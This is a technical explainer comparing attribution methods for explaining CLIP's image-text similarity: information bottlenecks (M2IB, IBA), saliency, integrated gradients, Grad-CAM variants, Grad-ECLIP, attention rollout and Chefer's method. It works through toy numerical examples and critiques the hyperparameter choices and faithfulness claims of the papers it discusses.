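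3. Fit the mask as in IBA, with 10 noisy copies and 10 Adam steps at a learning rate of 1, but use the copies' cosines with e in place of the classification loss.
4. Calculate D for every feature and add it up within each patch token. Arrange the 49 sums in a 7 × 7 grid and enlarge it to the size of the photo.
5. For the text map, swap the two sides. The bottleneck goes into the text encoder, the target is the photo's vector, and each text token gets a score.

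The text map gives each token a score, and a rare medical term may consist of several tokens. Anyone who wants one score per word has to decide how to combine the token scores.

Ten steps are about enough to bring the mask values λ close to 0. Each λ is the sigmoid of a parameter α, 1/(1 + e^(−α)), and α starts at 5. With these settings, Adam changes α by roughly 1 per step, so after ten steps α can reach about −5, where λ is 0.007. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference with other learning rates or more steps.

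### Layer, noise and β

In Wang and colleagues' MRI and CT examples, the highlighted area grows as β falls. More surprisingly, they found that the maps had similar top-ranked regions when β was much too large or much too small.

The formula for D suggests why. In both cases the mask is probably close to uniform, either nearly closed or nearly open. If every λ is the same, the only term in D that differs between patches is λ²f², so the map ranks patches by the size of their features. Rescaling the colours then makes a nearly closed mask and a nearly open one look the same. The map may look sensible if large features happen to coincide with objects, even though it no longer depends on the caption. Changing the caption and checking whether the map changes is an easy way to catch this failure.

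The noise variance σ² has a similar effect to β. Wang and colleagues explain that very small noise hardly disturbs the layer, whatever the mask. Suppose a feature varies between photos with variance 1, and λ is fixed at 0.1. With σ² = 1, the noisy feature transmits 0.006 nats. With σ² = 0.01, it transmits 0.40 nats, about 65 times as much. A low λ therefore means that the model lost the feature only if there was enough noise to obscure what remained. Because σ² and β interact, Wang and colleagues search for them together.

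They say a bottleneck placed in too early a layer keeps the model from forming informative features, and one placed too late has little effect. They also found text maps more stable than image maps.

To choose the settings, they tried layers 7, 8 and 9 with three values each of β and σ² (1, 0.1 and 0.01), for 27 combinations. They used 500 pairs from Conceptual Captions, a set of web images with captions, and 500 from MS-CXR, a set of chest X-rays with descriptions of the findings. They scored each combination by ROAR+, which measures how much worse the model gets after retraining without the highlighted parts, so a higher score is better. Each figure below is an average of three runs.

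| Map | Lowest ROAR+ | Highest ROAR+ | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web images | 5.63 | 12.72 | Layer 9, β = 0.1, σ² = 1 |
| Web captions | 8.46 | 18.16 | Layer 9, β = 0.1, σ² = 1 (tied with β = 1, σ² = 0.1) |
| X-ray images | 25.20 | 37.17 | Layer 9, β = 0.1, σ² = 1 |
| X-ray descriptions | 8.92 | 15.77 | Layer 7, β = 1, σ² = 1 |

For web images, the best combination scored more than twice as high as the worst, and both were at layer 9. Scores did not vary smoothly around the best combination. At layer 9 with σ² = 1, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01 gave scores of 7.75, 12.72 and 8.88. At layer 8, the same three values gave 12.08, 10.33 and 10.05. For X-ray images, the runner-up scored 36.99 with layer 8, β = 0.01 and σ² = 0.01, settings far from those of the best combination.

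Some of this variation is surely chance. In their main test on web images, Wang and colleagues report a standard error of 0.85 for this score over five runs. If the runs in the search varied as much, an average of three would have a standard error of about 1.1, and the actual error may well be larger because the search used fewer pairs. The difference between 12.72 and 12.08 would then be meaningless. The range from 5.63 to 12.72 is wider than i.i.d. noise of that size would usually produce across 27 combinations, so the settings probably do matter, but the search results are too noisy to identify the best one reliably.

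Wang and colleagues warn that M2IB is sensitive to these settings and advise considering several metrics, example maps and the purpose of the explanation. They add that a setting with a slightly lower ROAR+ score sometimes gives a more attractive map, because ROAR+ uses only the top quarter of the pixels or the top half of the tokens and ignores differences among the rest. Choosing by appearance is risky because it selects for plausibility. Bourigault et al. also used a grid search on 500 pairs from each of the same two datasets to choose the settings for *CA-M2IB*, a follow-up to M2IB.

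### Part of the sea, part of the bridge

M2IB sometimes highlights only part of an object that the caption mentions. Wang and colleagues discuss two examples, one with the sea and one with a bridge. They suspect CLIP relies on only a few patterns in the image, in which case the map would be accurate in leaving out the rest.

The compression term could produce the same map even if CLIP used the whole sea. Suppose ten patches show the sea, and the similarity is 0.30 with all ten, 0.28 with three and 0.20 with none. Suppose also that the compression term subtracts 0.005 for each patch kept.

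| What the mask keeps | Similarity | Objective | Objective with β halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patches | 0.30 | 0.250 | 0.275 |
| Three patches | 0.28 | 0.265 | 0.273 |
| No patches | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

At the original β, keeping three patches is best, and the other seven get low scores even though they also raise the similarity. Halving β brings the whole sea back into the map. Wang and colleagues also report that a smaller β enlarges the highlighted area. The compression term is therefore a plausible cause of the omission, but this result doesn't confirm it, because a smaller β would let in more of the image under either explanation. A better test would be to remove the part of the sea that the map left out and see whether the similarity fell.

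Wang and colleagues also show photos in which M2IB finds every occurrence of an object, where IBA might drop one. Using the cosine may help here. IBA's classification loss is almost flat once the probability is near 1, so keeping a second dog barely lowers it. CLIP's cosines usually stay far below 1, so a second dog can still raise the cosine by more than it adds to the information penalty, though this will vary from photo to photo. These few examples don't show that M2IB generally finds all the evidence, and it missed some in the sea and bridge examples.

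They don't recommend fixing the problem with an extremely small β, because the bottleneck would then stop compressing. More generally, they caution that attributing a model's success or failure to a set of features can be too simple, and that different attribution methods may give different results.

### Are the scores really bits?

IBA was appealing because it measured scores in bits, and a score of zero guaranteed that the network didn't need that region for its prediction. The M2IB paper describes its scores in the same terms, but they are harder to interpret.

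Mutual information is an average over many inputs, while M2IB fits its mask to one pair. If this photo were the only possible one, seeing Z couldn't reduce anyone's uncertainty about it, and both mutual informations in the objective would be zero. For a single photo, M2IB calculates D, the distance between that photo's noisy features and the reference distribution. Averaging D over many photos, each with its own mask, would give an upper bound on the information that Z carries, and the D for a single photo is one contribution to that average. This also applies to IBA.

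The derivation of the fit term also assumes that, for a given photo, the noisy layer Z doesn't depend on the caption. In practice the mask is optimised using the caption, so it can put information about the caption into Z that the derivation doesn't account for.

The reference distribution causes a problem specific to M2IB. In IBA, the reference is the same as the noise, so a closed mask gives zero. In M2IB, as the paper defines it, the reference has variance 1 while the noise has variance σ². At λ = 0, the formula for D becomes

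D = ½(σ² − 1) − ln σ

With σ² = 0.1, this is −0.45 + 1.15 = 0.70 nats, or about 1 bit, for a feature that transmits no information. The table gives D in nats for a feature with f = 1.

| Mask | σ² = 1 | σ² = 0.1 | σ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.81 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 1.92 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.48 | 2.62 |
| λ = 0.9 | 2.21 | 3.36 | 4.51 |

ViT-B/32 has 768 features per token, so at σ² = 0.1 a patch of pure noise would score about 540 nats. D is still a valid upper bound, but no patch can reach zero, so IBA's guarantee about zero scores never applies.

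Subtracting the 0.70 would make a closed mask score zero without changing the ranking of the patches, since every patch has the same surplus, but the result would no longer be an upper bound on the information transmitted. For example, a normally distributed feature with mean 0 and variance 1 transmits 1.20 nats when λ is 0.5 and σ² is 0.1. The average of D is 1.48 nats, but subtracting 0.70 leaves 0.78, which is too low. Giving the reference the same variance as the noise instead makes a closed mask score zero and preserves the upper bound, with an average of 1.57 nats in this example.

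The problem disappears when σ² = 1, because the noise and the reference are then identical. The best setting in all four searches above had σ² = 1, with one tie, so the settings that Wang and colleagues favour happen to avoid the problem. Anyone who uses the method with a smaller σ² will encounter it.

Even at σ² = 1, a patch with a score of zero may have affected the similarity. By the tenth layer (layer 9), the summary token that CLIP reads out already contains information from the patches. The paper's formula applies the mask to the layer's whole output, which includes the summary token, but a map of the photo has no square for it. If the token already contains enough information about the dog, the optimisation can keep it, replace the dog's patches with noise and lose little similarity. Gandelsman and colleagues found that the direct contributions of the last four attention layers matter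 most, and only two of those layers come after a bottleneck at layer 9. A zero therefore guarantees only that the patch was unnecessary in the last two layers, not in CLIP as a whole. As with IBA, even this holds only if the noise leaves the similarity largely intact.

M2IB's scores also depend on how far a feature lies from 0, whereas IBA's depend on how far it lies from its usual value. For example, a feature that equals 5 in every photo carries no information about any particular photo. At λ = 0.5, IBA would assign it 0.32 nats, and M2IB with σ² = 1 would assign it 3.44.

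A β of 0.1 may be too large for the compression term in the paper, which sums the divergence over the whole layer (50 tokens with 768 features each, or 38,400 features). At λ = 0.1, with σ² = 1 and typical values around 1, this sum would be about 590 nats. The penalty would be 59, while a cosine can't change by more than 2, so the best mask would be almost completely closed. If the penalty used the average over features instead, it would be about 0.0015, small enough for differences in similarity to matter.

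So β probably multiplies an average in practice. Wang and colleagues note that the best maps usually come from settings where the fit and compression terms have a similar scale, which is consistent with averaging. The IBA library also applies β to the mean information loss, with a default of 10, equivalent to 10/k on the sum. To interpret M2IB's scores as amounts, a reader would need to check in Wang and colleagues' released code whether the reference has variance 1 or σ² and whether the compression term is a sum or an average.

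Until then, M2IB's scores are safer for ranking patches within one map than for comparing amounts between photos or models. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025), which proposes a replacement, names strong assumptions and randomness as common weaknesses of bottleneck methods for CLIP.

### Sound and other inputs

M2IB needs two encoders whose outputs lie in a shared embedding space, so that their cosine similarity is meaningful. Nothing in the derivation is specific to photos or sentences. Wang and colleagues tested it mainly on CLIP with ViT-B/32, but they expect it to work on other CLIP architectures and other models with such encoders.

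Wang and colleagues also applied M2IB to ImageBind, a 2023 model that handles six kinds of input, including sound, depth and thermal images. Its training aligned the vectors of the other five kinds with image vectors, so any two kinds can be compared. To explain why a sound matches a photo, M2IB uses the sound's vector as the target and puts the bottleneck into the image encoder. They report that this took little extra work, and they show maps for images and text paired with sound. They didn't score these maps, so the examples show that the method runs on such models but give little evidence of its accuracy.

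M2IB's reliance on a shared space limits which models it can work with. A model that takes in a photo and writes an answer word by word outputs a series of probabilities for the next word, and may have no pair of vectors to compare. M2IB's cosine similarity has no direct equivalent in such a model, so applying the method would require a new fit term.

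## Gradient methods

M2IB uses gradients of the similarity score to fit its mask. Gradient methods skip the mask and compute a map directly from the gradients. This is faster, and the scores can be negative, so a map can show evidence against the caption. But a gradient measures the effect of a very small change, which can differ greatly from the effect of replacing a feature with noise.

### The slope at one point

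Let S be the similarity score with the caption held fixed, and let xᵢ be one number in the input, such as the red value of a pixel. The gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ is the slope of S with respect to xᵢ, so if xᵢ rises by a small amount δ, S changes by about δ × ∂S/∂xᵢ. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all pixels.

Plain saliency, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented for image classifiers, uses these slopes as the map. For each pixel it takes the largest absolute slope among the three colour values:

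saliency(p) = max over colours c of |∂S/∂x(p,c)|

The saliency map has a value for every pixel, whereas M2IB's map has 49 cells. Unlike a bottleneck map, the saliency map shows where a tiny edit to the photo would change the score most. But taking the absolute value removes the sign, so a pixel that lowers the score looks the same as one that raises it. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, also describe saliency maps as highly sensitive to noise.

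A more basic problem is saturation. Suppose S(x) = min(x, 1), where x is the amount of evidence for a dog, and the photo has x = 2. The slope there is 0, so x gets a saliency of 0, yet removing x would lower S from 1 to 0. So unlike zero bits in IBA, a zero slope doesn't guarantee that the input is unnecessary for the prediction.

Parts of CLIP's network can saturate even though its cosine similarities rarely come near their maximum of 1. For example, the softmax that produces attention weights becomes almost flat when one patch has nearly all the weight.

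### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to handle saturation. The method measures the slope at many points on a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average:

1. Choose a baseline, such as a black image.
2. Create a series of inputs between the baseline and the photo. With a black baseline, these are dimmed copies of the photo.
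3. Calculate the slope for every pixel in every copy.
4. Average each pixel's slopes and multiply by the difference between its value in the photo and in the baseline.

For S(x) = min(x, 1) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, four evenly spaced points between them are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. The slopes at these points are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Multiplying this average by 2, the difference between the input and the baseline, gives 1, the full change in S.

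This is an instance of a property called completeness:

Σ IGᵢ = S(x) − S(x′)

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the scores. If a photo scores 0.27 with "a photo of a dog" and the baseline scores 0.19, the pixel scores add up to 0.08, and the sum over a region is that region's share. M2IB's nats don't add up to any part of the similarity. Completeness also provides a check on the calculation, because a large gap between the two sides means step 2 used too few points.

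Integrated gradients can also credit two objects when either one would be enough. Suppose two dogs supply x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 to the score S = min(x₁ + x₂, 1). On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both partial derivatives of S are 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each dog gets 0.5. A bottleneck could drop one of the dogs without lowering S.

Integrated gradients can also explain a preference between captions. The method is linear in the function it explains, so the map for the difference S_dog − S_cat is the dog map minus the cat map. A patch of fur that adds 0.02 to both scores gets 0 in the difference map. Subtracting one M2IB map from another has no comparable meaning, because each comes from its own optimisation. COCOA, a variant of integrated gradients, makes such comparisons with sets of positive and negative examples, though Huang and colleagues object that the extra examples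 may bring in irrelevant context.

### The choice of baseline

Because of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), a pixel that equals the baseline gets a score of zero, however the model uses it. If the baseline is a black image, the fully black pixels of a black dog score zero. A white baseline would fix this but cause the same problem for a white dog.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-zero embedding as the baseline, and they note that most networks have a baseline whose prediction is near zero. It is less clear whether CLIP has one. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (Cui and Fan, 2026) lists CLIP's outputs for two matching image-text pairs as 29.1 and 35.1, and as 16.3 and 14.1 when the texts are swapped. These appear to be cosines multiplied by 100. If mismatched pairs score around 0.15, a black image may well have a positive score too, and integrated gradients would explain only the difference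 between that score and the input's. Bottleneck methods require a related choice of distribution for the noise that replaces a feature.

The main theoretical argument for integrated gradients is that several sets of axioms single it out. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a non-zero score. Saliency fails this in the min(x, 1) example. Another axiom, implementation invariance, requires identical scores for any two networks that compute the same function. A method that reads an internal layer, as M2IB does, can violate this axiom because two such networks may compute different values at that layer.

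*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the claim that only integrated gradients satisfies a list of desirable axioms including these two. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms therefore don't show that a straight-line path from a black image is the right way to remove an object from a photo.

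### Grad-CAM on a convolutional network

*Grad-CAM* (2016) avoids pixel-level noise by working in the last convolutional layer, but this makes the map coarser. It accepts any target that has a gradient, including a class score or a caption.

Let Aₖ(u,v) be the value of feature k in the cell at row u and column v of an H × W grid. Grad-CAM then takes three steps:

1. Calculate the slope of S with respect to every feature in every cell.
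2. Average the slopes of each feature over all the cells to get one weight per feature: αₖ = (1/HW) Σ ∂S/∂Aₖ(u,v).
3. Combine the features in each cell using these weights: M(u,v) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(u,v)).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two features have weights 0.10 and −0.05. A cell on the dog has feature values of 2 and 0, so it scores 0.20. A cell on the cat has values of 0 and 3, so it scores −0.15, which ReLU turns into 0. Without ReLU, the map would show that the cat counts against "dog".

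ResNet-50 and similar networks average each feature over the grid and then apply a linear classifier. The slope for a feature is therefore the same in every cell, so the averaging in step 2 does no harm. Before ReLU, the cells' scores add up to the class score, apart from a constant. CLIP's vision transformer does not average its features over the grid.

### What changes in CLIP's transformer

CLIP uses only the summary token from the last layer's output, so the gradients for the patch tokens there are exactly zero and Grad-CAM produces a blank map. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore applied Grad-CAM to features from the second-to-last layer. They found that the maps highlighted points unrelated to the caption and concluded that the layer outputs of a vision transformer are unsuitable for this kind of method.

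Averaging may be part of the reason. Suppose the summary token draws on only one of 49 patches, a patch of the dog, and the slope for some feature is 0.49 there and 0 everywhere else. The average slope is 0.01. If the feature's value is 1 on the dog and 10 on a patch of wall, Grad-CAM gives the dog 0.01 and the wall 0.10, even though the wall had no effect. Multiplying each patch's feature value by its own slope would give 0.49 for the dog and 0 for the wall. The problem could be less severe in practice because real attention is rarely so selective.

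Another adaptation takes the weights from the summary token's gradient and applies them to the patch tokens. At the output of the last layer, this fills in the blank map, but the patch tokens there do not affect the similarity. The map shows which patch tokens have features that would raise the similarity if the summary token had them.

"Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" can therefore refer to many different methods. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes six places in a transformer layer that could supply the features and two ways to weight them. Over the 12 layers of ViT-B/16, this gives 144 possible maps. The paper shows such maps for one photo of a terrier that an ordinary ViT-B/16 classifier had labelled correctly. Some maps concentrated on the dog, some on its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Maps from the middle layers often looked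 more plausible than those from the last layer.

Wall and colleagues also audited 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a close variant on vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 26 either justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that applied Grad-CAM to transformers. Researchers who don't specify the layer and the weighting can choose the most attractive map, perhaps without meaning to. A weak Grad-CAM baseline in a comparison with M2IB may likewise be due to the version the researchers chose.

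*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) uses Grad-CAM to study how CLIP links attributes to objects. It takes activations and gradients from the final MLP layer of the image encoder (the small network that ends a transformer layer). In a standard CLIP transformer, the patch tokens have no gradient at that layer, so any non-zero weights would have to come from the summary token. The paper also describes the Grad-CAM target as a prompt's probability in one place and as its similarity to the image in another. These targets differ because only the probability depends on the other prompts. *TextCAM* (2025), which attaches text descriptions to class activation maps like Grad-CAM's, reports that Grad-CAM-style weights can be less stable in some transformers because the tokens mix.

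### Grad-ECLIP

Zhao and colleagues presented Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method built around CLIP's summary token, in *Gradient-based Visual Explanation for Transformer-based CLIP* (2024) and extended it the following year. The method uses the point in the last attention layer where the summary token collects information from the patches, rather than a layer's output.

Self-attention computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. The match between the summary token's query q and patch i's key kᵢ determines the attention weight aᵢ, and the value vᵢ is the content the patch supplies. The summary token receives o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ.

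Grad-ECLIP multiplies these values by two kinds of weight. The channel weights are the slopes of the similarity with respect to each entry c of o:

w_c = ∂S/∂o_c

If everything after the attention step were linear, the score would be roughly Σ w_c o_c. Substituting the formula for o splits this sum into one term per patch, aᵢ Σ w_c vᵢ_c. All patches share the same channel weights, so averaging gradients over positions, as Grad-CAM does, is unnecessary.

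The other kind are spatial weights. Zhao and colleagues found the attention weights aᵢ so sparse that the maps looked like raw attention and missed relevant regions. They replaced each aᵢ with a "loosened" weight:

λᵢ = Φ(q · kᵢ)

Φ rescales the matches so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Suppose three patches have matches of 10, 8 and 2 after the usual scaling. Softmax would give them attention weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003, while the loosened weights are 1, 0.75 and 0. The map is then

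Hᵢ = ReLU(Σ w_c λᵢ vᵢ_c)

For the caption's map, Grad-ECLIP uses the end-of-text token instead of the summary token. Zhao and colleagues use the last layer for images and sum the maps from the last eight layers for text. In their examples, the map for "holding" covers a person's hands and the map for "standing" covers the legs, while M2IB fails on both verbs. Grad-ECLIP took about 0.02 seconds per photo, compared with 0.58 for M2IB.

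Grad-ECLIP has no information penalty, so nothing in the method penalizes including a second dog in the map. But like saliency, it uses the gradient at a single point, and its approximation matches the score's gradient but not necessarily its value. It therefore lacks completeness, and the loosened weights move the sum of the map further from the similarity.

### Which model does Grad-ECLIP explain?

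CLIP's attention layers have several heads, each calculating its own attention weights from part of the features. Zhao and colleagues run the layer with a single head when they make a map. Cui and Fan argue that the map then explains a different model. When they made the same change to the last attention layer of the image encoder, without retraining, accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet-V2 photos fell from 55.90% to 2.22%. In one of their examples, the similarity of a matching pair fell from 29.1 to 17.6, while that of a mismatched pair rose from 16.3 to 22.5.

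Cui and Fan have a stake in the result because they wrote the paper after reviewers repeatedly asked them to compare their own attention-based methods with Grad-ECLIP. But the test is simple, and such a large drop in accuracy is strong evidence that the altered model computes something different from the original. Its maps might still highlight regions that the original model uses, but this would have to be tested on the original model.

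Grad-ECLIP can also use all the attention heads. Zhao and colleagues prefer a single head because the multi-head maps include some of the context around the object. But if CLIP uses that context, the multi-head map is more faithful, even though it is messier.

Cui and Fan also show that the channel-weighted part of Grad-ECLIP is the gradient of the score with respect to an attention weight. By the chain rule,

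∂S/∂aᵢ = Σ w_c vᵢ_c

This sum measures how much the similarity would rise if the summary token gave patch i slightly more weight. Grad-ECLIP can therefore show where more attention would help, which a bottleneck map doesn't measure. But a patch can score highly even if the model hardly used it, and the loosened weights make this more likely.

Loosening can even change the ranking of the patches. According to Cui and Fan, the algorithm first scales the query and keys to length 1. For a query (1, 0) and keys (0.8, 0.6) and (1.414, 1.414), the matches in ordinary attention are 0.8 and 1.414, so the second key ranks higher. After scaling, the matches are 0.8 and 0.71, so the first key ranks higher.

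### Evidence against the caption

Suppose the similarity of a photo with "a photo of a dog" is

S = 0.20 + 0.10 × min(dog, 1) − 0.03 × cat

and the photo has dog = 2, cat = 1 and a wall that has no effect. The score is 0.27, and with all three set to zero it would be 0.20.

| Method | Dog | Cat | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Saliency | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0 |
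| Bottleneck | Positive | About 0 | About 0 |

Saliency highlights only the cat and doesn't show that the cat lowers the score. The bottleneck highlights the dog but suppresses both the cat and the wall, so its map can't distinguish them. The amount of information in a patch can't be negative, so the map can't show that a patch lowers the score. Integrated gradients distinguishes the dog, the cat and the wall from one another.

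Grad-CAM and Grad-ECLIP calculate signed scores too, but ReLU then discards the negative ones. *IECLA* (2026), a study of how image regions contribute to a picture's emotion, found that heatmap methods were sometimes competitive at finding the right regions, but their non-negative scores couldn't represent opposing evidence.

Negative scores need careful interpretation, partly because of how a cosine works. An image vector of length 1 whose cosine with the caption is 0.27 has a component of 0.27 in the caption's direction and one of 0.96 at right angles to it. Multiplying each component by the gradient of the cosine gives +0.25 for the first and −0.25 for the second. The two always cancel because lengthening a vector doesn't change its angle to the caption. The component at right angles gets a negative score because it turns the vector away from the caption. A sofa that the caption doesn't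 mention could therefore get a negative score even if it doesn't contradict the caption.

The clearest evidence that negative scores are useful comes from captions. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (Nam, Im and colleagues, 2024) looks for words that don't fit the photo, such as "snowboard" in a caption for a photo without one. Its method, CLIP4DM, multiplies attention weights by their gradients and leaves out the usual ReLU. It averages the results over the last three layers, since multiplying layers could turn two negatives into a positive. It then flags words that score below a small negative threshold.

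The method was tested on FOIL, a set of captions in which one object has been swapped for a similar one. It gave the wrong word the lowest score in 73% of cases with ViT-B/32 and 84% with a larger CLIP model, ViT-H/14. ALOHa, which uses several other models and reference captions, found the wrong word in 40% of cases. Errors made by captioning models were harder to find. On HAT, a set of such captions with human annotations, the lowest-scoring phrase was a real error in 19% of cases with ViT-B/32 and 35% with ViT-H/14, compared with 20% for ALOHa.

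## Attention methods

Like Grad-ECLIP, attention methods examine how CLIP's summary token collects information from the patches, but they rely mainly on the attention weights, which determine how much the token takes from each patch.

### What the weights show

Each attention head in each layer computes a table of weights:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q and K hold the query and key vectors of all tokens, and d is the number of entries in each vector. Each token has a row in A, and the entries in that row are positive and add up to 1. The head uses each row as weights to average the value vectors in V, which gives the output O = AV. ViT-B/32 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one photo produces 144 tables of 50 × 50 weights.

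Raw attention, the simplest attention map, averages the heads of the last layer and shows the summary token's weights for the 49 patches. Readers may treat these weights as an explanation because they look like shares of a total and the model already computes them. If the weights are 0.35 for the dog and 0.50 for the wall, the wall seems to have contributed most.

But the weights don't account for the value vectors. The wall can have a weight of 0.50 even if its value vector has no effect on the similarity with "a photo of a dog". Raw attention also leaves out the other layers, where the wall's token may have taken in information from the dog. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) makes both objections to earlier work.

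Attention maps have a more basic problem in CLIP because the image encoder never receives the caption. An image's attention weights are therefore the same whether the caption is "a dog" or "a cat". Likewise, a caption's attention weights in the text encoder are the same for every image. A raw attention map may show what the summary token drew on, but it can't show why the resulting vector matches one caption better than another.

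### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before CLIP existed, researchers on language models were already debating whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested text classifiers that mostly used a recurrent network followed by one attention layer. The attention weights often correlated poorly with gradient-based measures of word importance. They could also construct very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, which suggests that neither set of weights explains the prediction.

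Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this conclusion depends on the definition of explanation, since an explanation can be informative without being the only one possible. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for one text at a time, while a model learns its attention together with its other parameters. So they trained complete models to match the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. They then took the weights from each model and held them fixed in a simple network that processed every word separately. This network performed better with the original weights than with the altered ones, which suggests that the original weights contained information about the words. On some datasets, though, uniform weights worked about as well as learned ones, so attention could explain little there.

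The two results are compatible. Suppose two patches of the same dog have identical value vectors and weights of 0.3 and 0.1. Swapping the weights doesn't change the output, so the difference between their weights has no meaning, but their combined weight of 0.4 may still be informative. Neither paper resolves the question for CLIP, where information passes through 12 attention layers instead of one.

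### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, accept that attention is not the same as explanation, but try to make the weights more useful by following them through all layers. A skip connection adds each token's old vector to what it receives from the others. If W is a layer's attention averaged over heads, rollout therefore uses

A = ½W + ½I

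where I is the identity matrix, which represents each token keeping its own content. Multiplying these matrices from the last layer back to the first gives the rollout. Each entry adds up all the paths by which one input token could reach a later token, and the strength of a path is the product of the weights along it.

Take a toy transformer with two layers and three tokens: summary, dog and wall. In the first layer, the wall token gives 0.4 of its attention to the dog and 0.6 to itself, and the other tokens attend only to themselves. In the second, the summary token gives 0.15 to itself, 0.35 to the dog and 0.50 to the wall. With the skip connection, the wall token is 0.2 dog and 0.8 wall after the first layer, and the summary token's weights in the second become 0.575, 0.175 and 0.25. The rollout scores are

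dog: 0.175 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.225

wall: 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20

Raw attention ranks the wall first, but rollout ranks the dog first because some of the information the summary token received from the wall had originally come from the dog.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. Rollout scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with this effect, compared with 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer. On a larger model for film-review sentiment, they compared the scores with input gradients instead, and every attention method had a correlation of 0.14 or less. Rollout's success on the verb task may therefore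 not carry over to other models.

Rollout still ignores the value vectors and the small network in each layer, and it assumes that every token keeps half of its content. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the tokens change. Rollout on CLIP's image encoder also gives an image the same map for every caption. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes the same limitation in classifiers, where the map doesn't depend on which class scores highest.

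### Chefer's method

Chefer and colleagues keep the idea of following attention through the layers, but weight it by gradients. CLIP's encoders use only self-attention, so a map of the photo takes four steps:

1. Run the photo and the caption through CLIP. Keep every attention table A in the image encoder and calculate ∇A, the slope of the similarity with respect to each weight.
2. Multiply each weight by its slope, replace negative products with zero and average over the heads: Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺.
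3. Start with R = I and update it from the first layer to the last: R ← R + ĀR.
4. Use the patch entries in the summary token's row of R as the map.

The same steps in the text encoder give a map of the caption, with the end-of-text token's row in place of the summary token's.

To see one update, return to the three tokens and suppose that the first layer has produced this R:

| Row | Summary | Dog | Wall |
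|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wall | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

The second layer has two heads. For the caption "a dog", the summary token's weights and slopes are as follows, with a slope of zero for its attention to itself:

| | Dog | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Head 2 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.4 × (−0.1) = −0.04, replaced by 0 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.03 |

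The other rows of Ā are zero because CLIP reads only the summary token after the last layer. Multiplying Ā by R and adding the result to R gives the summary token these scores:

dog: 0 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.106

wall: 0 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.03

Now change the caption to "a white wall". The attention weights stay the same, but the slopes might become −0.1 and 0.3 in the first head and 0.05 and 0.2 in the second. The averages are then 0.01 for the dog and 0.13 for the wall. Keeping the first layer's R unchanged for simplicity, the three methods give:

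| Method | "A dog": dog / wall | "A white wall": dog / wall |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.50 |
| Rollout | 0.225 / 0.20 | 0.225 / 0.20 |
| Chefer's method | 0.106 / 0.03 | 0.036 / 0.13 |

In Chefer's method, only the gradient makes the map depend on the caption. The gradient also brings in the value vectors, as in Grad-ECLIP, but Chefer's method uses the real attention weights and keeps the heads separate.

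Chefer and colleagues used an ImageNet classifier to test how their method depends on the target class. When they took the gradient of the correct class instead of the predicted one, the method's scores improved by about a point or less in two deletion tests, while the scores for raw attention and rollout didn't change. A small gain is expected, since the two classes are the same whenever the classifier is right.

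The method's main weakness is that it removes negative products before averaging across heads. In the example, the wall raises the similarity through one head and lowers it through the other. Its average is 0.01, but the method gives 0.03 because it leaves out the negative product. A patch that lowers the similarity overall can therefore appear to support the caption.

High attention can also inflate a patch's score. Suppose all value vectors contain the same component, and this component raises the similarity. Since the weights add up to 1, the summary token receives the whole component no matter how it distributes its attention. But multiplying weight by slope attributes most of the component's effect to the patches with the highest weights. This is a problem if those patches are unimportant.

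### Bright patches in the background

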